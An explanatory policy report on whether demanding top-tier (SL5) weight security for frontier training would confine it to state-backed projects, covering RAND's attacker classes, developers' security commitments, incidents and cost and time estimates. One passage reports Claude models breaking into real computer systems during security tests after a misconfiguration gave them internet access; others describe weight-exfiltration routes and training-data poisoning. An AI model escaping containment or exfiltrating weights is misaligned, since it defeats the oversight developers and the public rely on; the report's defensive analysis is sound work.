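# Would requiring top-tier weight security confine frontier AI training to state-backed projects?

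## What is top-tier weight security, and why might it end private frontier training?

Weight security is the protection of a trained AI model's weights against theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without its developer's restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, but RAND judged that it was not yet possible.

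A government worried about foreign states stealing powerful models could still require SL5 before letting developers train them. Before starting a frontier training run (one meant to match or exceed the most capable models of its time), a developer would have to show that it could protect the resulting model from those states. If no private company can meet that standard without a state's resources, the rule might end private frontier training, whether or not its drafters intended that.

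### What a thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The architecture fixes the order of the operations. The weights are numbers used in those operations, and training adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage. Producing them takes data, research and a great deal of computing. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

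A thief skips all of that. To use the stolen weights, he needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference, the running of a finished model. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorize, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer's monitoring of users doesn't stop him, because it happens on the developer's servers and the stolen copy runs elsewhere. No one can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, and pointed to models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

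Stolen weights reveal some, but not all, of a developer's methods, the techniques and design knowledge that let it build the next model more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which studied how to protect these methods, reports that improvements in them halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights provide a working model almost at once.

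Weights are also easier to guard than methods. They sit in one very large file, and few people need to read the whole of it. Methods are scattered through code, documents, chat messages and the memories of staff, and a short conversation can give one away. This gives regulators a practical reason to start with weights, but even if a rule about weights were perfectly enforced, someone could still reach the same capabilities by obtaining the methods.

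### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3 in place. The last column below gives one of the many measures each level adds.

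| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Level that should stop it | One measure the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication for staff accounts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
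| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
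| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | SL5 | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The SL4 measure is a good example of these defences because it can still work after an attacker gets in. Frontier weights are large, and sending a two-terabyte file out of the building over a link physically limited to one megabit per second would take about six months, which gives the defenders time to notice. The cap has to be in hardware because an attacker of this class may already control the software. For SL4 and above, RAND advises against trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

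The classes rank operations, so one intelligence service can run operations in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers operations against the few targets such a state cares about most. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants its model, which the developer can only guess.

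An OC5 operation has ten times the people of an OC4 operation, up to a hundred times the budget, and years instead of one year. Its 1,000 people have skills years ahead of the public state of the art, and they include specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical break-ins as well as in hacking. They can also draw on legal cover and the interception of communications networks. The $1 billion budget is for one operation, on top of the tools and access the state already has. RAND stresses this because defenders often estimate what an attack would cost from scratch, while a state that has built a capability for earlier targets pays only to use it again. Of the 38 attack methods RAND examined, its experts thought eight were likely infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company could therefore have excellent protection against criminals and still have no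 defence against those eight.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of SL5 in practice. It is a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from the frontier developers. The draft describes a network with an air gap, meaning complete separation from all outside networks. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where machines handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit restricts bandwidth across the enclave's boundary, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The buildings follow an applicable subset of the rules for a SCIF, the kind of facility in which US agencies handle their most sensitive classified information, with shielding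 against stray radio emissions. The draft also calls for AI chips that can shut out their own host computer, a form of confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip). According to the draft, current chips fall short of this requirement.

RAND is more cautious about the top of its scale. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker or most of that class's operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply, with some holding that the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone and others that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

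### Security as a condition of a licence

A training licence is official approval that a developer must hold before it starts a frontier training run. The United States does not require one. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) finds no single federal law that governs AI development. The nearest equivalent to a licence is a review that grew out of an executive order of June 2026. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described the review as voluntary, at least in name, and as a check on models before public release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called it a de facto licensing system and noted in October that the administration had still not published the framework. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on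 AI, but What About the Government?*, the companies' wider duties rest largely on nominally voluntary agreements backed by the threat of executive sanctions. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* asks Congress for a statutory licence, independent safety evaluation and liability rules.

The difference between approval before training and approval before release matters a good deal for weight security. Partly trained weights are on the developer's machines from early in the run, and the developer's own staff may use the finished model for months before any customer does. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection, and three of them (training, research and internal use) can come before release. If a regulator first inspects a model's security just before launch, a foreign intelligence service may already have the weights.

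A licence with a security condition would work in the other direction. The developer applies, describes the planned run and its location, and shows how it will protect the weights. The licensing body refuses if the protection falls short. Nobody can test in advance whether a system would survive a billion-dollar operation, so an official would have to inspect the security measures and trust that together they would be enough. RAND says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closer to something an inspector could use, because it extends an existing US government catalogue of security controls, but this first version concentrates on the items that take years to prepare.

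The condition would also have to last beyond the training run, since a thief can take the weights at any time while they exist. This would be difficult for an ordinary AI business. RAND's SL5 keeps weights on an isolated network "except for production use", meaning when the model serves customers, and RAND says that developers need more research before they can serve customers at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, which would value a model mainly for internal work. So a company might satisfy an SL5 condition while it trained and studied a model, but fail it once it offered the model to the public. A developer that planned to publish its weights could not satisfy the condition.

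### The argument in steps

The case that such a licence would confine frontier training to state-backed projects has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The licensing body approves a frontier training run only if the developer can protect the resulting weights at SL5.
2. No private developer has SL5 today.
3. No private developer can reach SL5 by its own efforts in useful time.
4. A state can reach SL5, or can bring a developer up to it.
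5. Therefore only state-backed projects will receive licences.

Premise 1 stipulates a rule, and a legislature could write a different one, such as a rule whose demands rise in stages. Premise 2 is a claim about present practice. Premise 3 is a forecast with two important qualifications. "By its own efforts" allows for a company succeeding with help. "In useful time" means before the delay makes the licence pointless, either because developers outside the regulator's reach have moved ahead or because the proposed model is out of date. People who think SL5 is three years off and people who think it is ten years off may both accept the premise for a run planned for next spring, but disagree about whether the rule would close the frontier to private companies or only delay them.

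RAND wrote that reaching SL5 would likely require assistance from the national security community. For premise 4, the argument also depends on that assistance being enough to reach SL5. But RAND judged that SL5 was not possible in 2024, and it made no exception for governments.

Three outcomes are possible, depending on which of these premises hold. If the first three hold and the fourth fails, nobody qualifies and licensed frontier training halts. If the third fails for the richest developers, a few large incumbents receive licences and everyone else drops out. If all four hold, the state becomes indispensable, and the usual prediction is that frontier training moves into government projects. But that prediction does not follow from the premises until "state-backed" is defined.

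### Three kinds of state backing

A private company can receive government help and remain private, keeping its buildings, staff and weights while the state supplies what the company cannot provide for itself. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows how responsibilities might be divided, since it replaces several government functions with private ones. The company's own security chief or site manager accredits the facility, and a company vetting scheme replaces security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation and leave open whether it is strong enough. If it is not, they suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers. A developer that used any of these would depend on the state for part of its security but would still decide what to train and whom to sell to.

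In a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, the state owns the site and a private or non-profit body runs it, as at most US national laboratories. The researchers might be the same people who would have worked in the company's own data centre, on the same payroll, but they would be working on government property. The contract would determine who owns the resulting weights and what anyone may do with them.

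The government could also run the project itself, either through a new organisation or through nationalisation, which means taking ownership or direct control of an existing developer or its frontier work. Such a project is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, but Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government began and oversaw that project, while private companies began and paid for modern AI. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that the state should take the companies over because oligarchs should not hold something he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such demands, and distinguishes between central management of a technology and outright government ownership of it. A private developer whose engineers hold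 clearances and whose building has government accreditation fits neither category well.

If "state-backed" includes projects that merely receive government help, the conclusion follows almost from the first three premises alone. If no developer can reach SL5 without that help, any developer that gets a licence must have had it. This result is fairly mild, because private frontier training continues with the government supplying security, and the licence holders may be mostly today's largest companies.

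If "state-backed" instead means a site the government owns, the argument needs a further premise, either that government help to a private company at its own site would not achieve SL5 or that the government would refuse to give that help. If it means a project the government runs itself, the argument must also rule out a contractor working on a state-owned site. None of the four premises establishes these points, and neither does the evidence for those premises, such as evidence that SL5 is hard or that companies cannot vet staff as agencies can. It would be easy to defend the conclusion in the mild sense and then draw consequences that follow only from the strong sense.

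Even on the mild reading, the government would have more power than the licence's text suggests, because it would both set the condition and control the help developers need to meet it. It could apply the same published standard to every applicant and still decide who trains frontier models by choosing whose engineers to clear and whose buildings to accredit.

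## How well do frontier developers protect their weights today?

The argument's second premise, that no private developer has SL5 today, is almost certainly true. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and a developer that trains on current AI chips does not meet the SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft, however good the rest of its security is.

It is harder to say how far below SL5 the companies are, because no frontier developer publishes a full security audit. Some details have to stay secret because attackers could use them. Outsiders have to work from the companies' promises and publicly known incidents.

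### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discloses the most about its security. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection for more dangerous models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, ASL-2 security should stop opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 security should stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

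The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is more precise. Under ASL-3, the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the policy specifies which attackers this includes.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 security? | Nearest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime | Yes | OC1 to OC3 |
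| Terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | Yes | Up to OC3 |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | Below OC4 |
| Employees who pose a basic insider risk | Yes | OC3 |
| Sophisticated insiders | No | OC3 or higher |
| Insiders whom a state has compromised | No | OC4 or OC5 |
| State programmes using novel attack chains | No | OC4 or OC5 |

The matches in the last column are approximate, and Anthropic did not make them. A novel attack chain is a sequence of break-in steps that defenders have not seen before, often using flaws unknown to the software's maker. Leading intelligence services have the staff and money to find such flaws and combine them. Because Anthropic excludes these chains, it also excludes essentially all OC5 operations and probably most OC4 ones.

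The exclusion of insiders used to be narrower. In the change log that Anthropic (2026) keeps for the policy, an entry of 14 May 2025 describes a "minor revision" to a footnote. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded any sophisticated insider, including one with no state behind him, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards that same month. RAND expects SL3 to deal with an employee who has access, so ASL-3 security may fall short of SL3 on this point. (The matching numbers are a coincidence of two separate scales.)

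The controls are substantial. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of measures it planned for ASL-3, many of them already in place. More than one person must approve access to the weights, and the access is temporary. Researchers get tools that do not expose the weights directly, and company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them, and to sweep its premises for listening devices. A criminal group would find much of this hard to get past. However, the list was explicitly non-binding, and nobody outside the company has published a check of which items work as described.

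Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but kept the ASL-3 protections as a minimum for its most powerful models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic says it hopes and expects that these measures will keep it highly protected against most attackers, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This caveat is reasonable, but a licensing body that required SL5 would be asking for such an assurance against the most capable attackers.

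The roadmap's largest security goal is a company-wide hardening effort that aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added data-centre physical security to that effort because it was building more data centres of its own. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But on these dates, the hardening could finish several months after the models most worth stealing appear.

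Anthropic has also begun to experiment with isolation, which is central to SL5. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much isolation reduced productivity. It had put most of its effort into this work and had not given physical security the same attention. It plans to run some inference in isolated environments in the near future. An air-gapped prototype can help a developer learn how isolation affects its work, but if the building lacks the physical protections of an SL5 site, a foreign intelligence service could still send someone in.

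Anthropic's public roadmap omits details that would help attackers. All full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the company's own oversight body) can read the complete version.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with "Critical" above "High". For models that have reached the Critical level, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, the company must add safety and security controls during development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay on the security of models inside AI companies, treats this requirement as an exception among company policies. It comes close to what a training licence would need, because it protects a model before any customer uses it.

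But the clause does not settle how strong the extra security must be, and the essay found the details vague or missing. The essay also pointed out that a company may never test some of the models it uses internally, such as research versions trained to behave badly or versions with their safety limits removed. An untested model might have crossed the Critical threshold without triggering the clause. These models could also be especially valuable to a thief, who would not have to remove the safeguards.

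More recent news about OpenAI comes second-hand from the business magazine Inc. Russia, which relayed a report by Axios in November 2026. It wrote that OpenAI had strengthened the protection of its research infrastructure and introduced a system called Control Room, which lets staff watch and quickly stop the computing jobs that models run inside the company. This should help against a model that misbehaves, but it is unclear how much it would hinder a foreign intelligence service.

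Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. The broadest comparison of such documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI. It scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers recorded supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

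Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. Security against theft was only part of the test. It fell under risk treatment, along with safeguards against misuse, and the median score for risk treatment was 21%.

These scores measure what the companies wrote down, so a developer would score badly if it kept excellent defences secret and could score well by promising a lot and doing little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they graded whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The scores therefore cannot show where a company falls on RAND's scale or which attackers Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI could stop.

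The grading shows that the companies have committed to little that a regulator could enforce. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. None of these findings suggests that any of the twelve guarantees protection against an OC5 operation.

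### Why ordinary certificates don't settle it

Security certification works poorly for frontier training, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains. In other industries, companies often answer doubts about their security by having an outside assessor check them against a published standard, and customers rely on the result. The paper surveys widely used standards, including the US government's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audit scheme, and compares their assumptions with the design of a data centre that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models.

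Its main finding was that nobody had designed security standards for AI training clusters. Defences in a conventional data centre focus on traffic entering and leaving. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data, and the equipment connecting them often has nowhere for a security tool to inspect the traffic. Monitoring software that works for an office network may be too slow. An attacker who got into the separate network that administrators use to control the machines could spread across the whole cluster.

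Checkpoints are another gap. During a long run, the developer regularly saves the state of the model as a checkpoint so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the partly trained weights, and the think tank found that existing standards did not adequately address who could reach these copies or tamper with them. Outside classified sites, the standards also rarely call for enough protection against stray electronic emissions, although the SL5 draft treats such protection as part of a secure building.

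The analysis compares documents without inspecting any company's data centre, so it cannot show that a particular developer is insecure. A company may have filled every gap with its own controls, but an outsider would still have no accepted criteria for checking them. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing standard, as the SL5 Task Force did in its draft.

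### The estimate of SL3

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier developers as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 on RAND's scale, enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not nation-states. The essay gives no method for this judgement and no separate rating for each company, so the estimate is best read as one specialist's opinion.

The estimate fits Anthropic's own account of its security. The essay also finds signs of progress beyond SL3 in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026. Anthropic restricts machines to a list of approved programs, which the essay counts as an SL4 measure. It also limits how fast data can leave. RAND's SL4 requires this limit to be enforced in hardware, but Anthropic enforces it in the network, so an attacker who controlled the network equipment might be able to remove it.

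RAND's levels are cumulative, so a few SL4 measures don't put a company at SL4, and a company that had nearly everything in SL3 but could not stop a capable insider would strictly still be at SL2. Given the public evidence, it is therefore safer to place Anthropic somewhere between SL2 and SL3 than at SL3. For companies that disclose less, the same placement would be a guess.

Even an accurate estimate could go out of date without any change in a company's defences, because AI models now help attackers find flaws and write code to exploit them. The essay reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If a criminal group can use a model to do work that once needed a large team of specialists, the defences that stopped such groups in 2024 may no longer stop them.

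### Lapses, leaks and copied capabilities

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. RAND counted leaks of Meta and Mistral models, but those came from people with legitimate access rather than outside attackers who broke in.

Several security failures at frontier developers have become public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before its planned announcement. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but the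 OpenAI case shows how methods can leak from systems that don't store weights.

The most instructive case came to light in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which works like a password that lets software send requests to a model. The contractors used models without permission, including Mythos Preview, which was then among Anthropic's most capable. This access was possible for several weeks, including about two weeks for Mythos Preview.

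Anthropic learned of the route only through a tip from outside the company. It closed the route that day and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Anthropic says that nobody took weights or breached its core networks. The contractors had been sending requests to a model on Anthropic's own servers, so the company could cut them off. If they had copied the weights, closing the route would not have stopped them from using the model.

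The same August report disclosed a longer failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flagged messages, so reviewers had none to check. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. The failure involved safeguards against misuse, not weight security, but it bears on how far to trust a company's belief that it would notice an intrusion. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reviews recorded activity afterward, still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

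Isolation can also fail through simple mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because of a configuration error in an outside firm's test environment. These incidents involved models getting out rather than attackers getting in to reach the weights, but an air gap also depends on nobody leaving a connection open.

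Reports that Chinese companies have "stolen" American models usually refer to distillation, or extraction, in which a company sends a rival's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted in this way. The extractor never obtains the original weights and needs only the model's answers, so a developer that sold public access to its model would be exposed even with perfect weight security. Evidence of extraction shows that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but it does not show that anyone has stolen the weights.

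### How much the silence is worth

The lack of any confirmed theft is some evidence that present defences work against criminals, but weaker evidence that they work against states. A gang that stole a frontier model would probably try to sell it, publish it or demand a ransom, and any of these could reveal the theft. An intelligence service would have good reasons to keep the theft secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice, and a state could run its copy for years on its own isolated machines.

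Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a leading intelligence service has stolen a company's weights, and that it would keep such a theft secret nine times out of ten. Hearing of no theft lowers the chance only to about 18%. If a criminal gang also starts at 20% but would keep the theft secret only one time in five, hearing of none lowers the chance to about 5%. The lack of publicly known thefts is therefore some evidence that OC1 to OC3 attackers haven't stolen weights, but almost no evidence about OC5 attackers, the ones against whom a government would demand SL5.

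A victim may also know of a theft and keep quiet, since disclosure would alarm customers and investors. Governments may know things they cannot publish. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee's report has a classified annex, although there is no public evidence that it describes stolen weights.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sought the missing information in letters to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) on 30 September 2026. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, describes the letters. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to model weights, and for the measures each company takes against such theft. He warned that a theft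 by China could erase the American lead in AI with a single click.

The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published a reply since. An earlier set of letters, which the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published, asked nine AI companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. Full answers to Khanna would be more useful than a yes or no, because a list of failed attempts would show which attackers the companies can detect, although it would omit any thefts they had missed.

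## How long would top-tier security take, and what would it cost?

The argument's third premise is that no private developer can reach SL5 on its own in useful time, so it depends on how long SL5 takes. The most optimistic published estimate is that existing technology is enough for a closed facility that only runs finished models, and the longest is that the full set of protections would take about five years of work. The most detailed plan that covers training aims for 2028 or 2029. There is much less evidence on cost, only one figure of "tens of billions" of dollars and one guess of a third of a developer's budget, neither with a published calculation.

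### Where the five-year figure comes from

The most often repeated estimate comes from the summary of RAND (2024), which warns that developing, implementing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND offered five years as an example and gave no derivation for it. The study's conclusion says only that some of the work for SL5 may take years. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, whose writer had talked to two of the study's authors, dropped the "e.g." and warned that the measures could take five years to implement.

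The figure may be older than the study. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024), Jeffrey Ladish already credited RAND with an estimate of up to five years, when RAND had published only a short interim report. Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, took the five years to cover some of the necessary research and development, and did not mention the time needed to install the results.

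RAND did not say when the five years begin, but it followed the estimate with advice to start soon, so they most naturally run from the start of serious work. Work that began when the study came out in 2024 would finish in 2029. Work that began with the founding of the SL5 Task Force in March 2025 would finish in 2030, and a developer that started in late 2026 would finish in late 2031. Treating 2029 as RAND's forecast assumes that somebody began in 2024, and RAND itself doubted that companies would begin without outside prompting.

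### The later estimates

Thiergart and colleagues' Task Force wants developers to be ready for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that they have the buildings, hardware and staff in place and can switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the group, says the switch would take three to six months. A developer that became ready at the end of 2029 might therefore reach SL5 in the middle of 2030.

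The group set these dates as goals and does not claim the industry is on course to meet them. The Institute thinks SL5 will probably arrive, on the default path, only after AI systems can automate AI research. That would be too late for the kind of developer the draft is mainly meant for.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a proposal by the 2024 RAND study's lead author for a two-to-three-year national effort to develop tools and techniques that make SL5 available as an option. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow successful prototypes, and the proposal sets no completion date for them. The two to three years is therefore not an estimate of how long it would take before somebody can train a frontier model at SL5.

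RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives the most recent and most optimistic estimate. It sets out a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models and concludes that builders could construct them today with proven technologies.

| Source and date | Method | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Interviews with 32 experts and a literature review | Developing and deploying measures against OC5 attackers | Five years, as an example |
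| Ladish, 2024 | Personal guess | Spending needed for SL5 | A third of a developer's budget |
| IFP, undated | Policy proposal | A national effort to make SL5 an option, then full-scale sites | Two to three years for the effort; tens of billions of dollars for the sites |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Nine months of workshops and research with industry and government specialists | SL5 readiness, then activation | 2028 or 2029, then up to six months |
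| RAND, August 2026 | Engineering design | Data centres that only run finished models | Possible now |

### Why a finished model is easier to protect

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", but in 2026 it described an SL5 data centre that could already be built. Technology had improved a little, but the conclusions differ mainly because RAND was assessing different things. In 2024 it considered everything a frontier developer does, including serving customers over the internet, and doubted that off-the-shelf products could protect a connected system from a determined state. The 2026 design is for a purpose-built site with limited connections, fixed software and few people inside.

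The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, so a link that brings questions in cannot carry weights out. For the parts most critical to security, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that each component meets its specification. Such proofs are practical only for small components that rarely change, so RAND keeps the features to a minimum. It recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that their restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototype work now. "Today" therefore means that the necessary technologies exist, but a customer would still have to wait for a centre to be built.

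Training and research would break most of these restrictions. A researcher's job is largely changing code, but the weight enclaves in the Task Force's draft run only tested and signed code. A site that only runs models would need code tested and signed when operators install a new version, while a research group might need this many times a day.

Training also needs huge amounts of outside data, and an air gap does not stop an attack that arrives with the data. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, explained the problem in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. People usually carry data and security updates into an isolated network on USB sticks. Malware can copy itself onto a stick to enter the network, then put stolen information on the next stick that someone carries out. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges,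 could spread between machines this way.

Training data can be harmful even when it contains no malware, because an attacker can plant text on the public internet in the hope that a model trained on it will later misbehave. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers hold all incoming data in an isolated staging area until it has passed automated screening and human review. But nobody could read a modern training set in full (RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's exceeded ten terabytes), so people would have to review samples or items that the software had flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that present screening methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that they don't know whether research will produce better ones. Engineers can plan for the years that chips and buildings take, but nobody can predict when better screening methods will arrive, if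 they do.

The Task Force's draft covers a developer's research and software as well as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways an attacker might obtain a developer's methods, and they point out that some methods can leak through a glimpse of a screen. Nearly everyone in a research building knows part of how a model was made, while few people need to know this in a facility that only runs the finished model.

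The inference centre is therefore of limited help to a company seeking a training licence. The company could move a model there after training, and IFP suggests using pilot facilities as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous, but by then the weights would have spent months on the machines that trained them. If the licence required SL5 from the start of the run, the company would need an SL5 training site, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

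### What takes the longest

RAND advises developers that need to climb several security levels within a few years to start work that cannot be rushed early, while they are still working on the basics. AI chips may take longest, because developers do not design most of the chips they buy. The Task Force's draft requires each chip to hold its own cryptographic identity and keys, keep its host computer out of its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, resist physical tampering, and run only authorised code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do part of this, but they depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Nvidia and other sellers of confidential computing also do not promise to stop physical attacks. Nevo made the same complaint in 2024 about the H100, then the only Nvidia chip with confidential computing, so the newer generation has not closed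 that gap.

An attacker may also be able to combine permitted operations. Suppose a chip accepts only approved programs, but one copies weights into temporary memory and another exports the contents of that memory. Each may be harmless when used as intended, but together they leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's built-in software checks the sequence of tasks. Alternatively, developers could combine small operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. With this second remedy, developers would not have to wait for a chipmaker, but their software would be more complicated and the chips would still not be tamper-proof.

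Developers have to press for new security features while the chipmaker is still settling the basic design, and those features then take years to develop. An SL5 rule passed next year would come too late for the chips released soon afterwards.

The draft applies its SCIF-style building rules to every machine on the SL5 network and every place from which staff use that network, including a research office in San Francisco that connects to a data centre elsewhere. Entrances need vestibules that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee, and the racks in the weight enclaves need their own shielding. A developer that only wants to prevent weight theft could follow fewer of these rules than one that also wants to protect its methods or prevent sabotage.

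*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that building security into a data centre from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features have to be included at the start. Data centres now being built without these features might need expensive alterations or never qualify as top-tier. IFP wants the government to study which existing sites could be converted, suggesting that nobody has a good answer yet.

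Vetting staff also takes time. The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels, and investigators would interview everyone in the top two, along with their references. Only employees at the highest level could enter a protected zone without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs.

Restrictions on moving data out of a weight enclave could determine where a developer can train. When two sites train one model together, they must repeatedly exchange updates. Each update contains roughly one number per weight, so without compression it is about as large as the model. If a bandwidth limit made stealing the weights take months, sending each uncompressed update would also take months, and a training run needs a great many updates.

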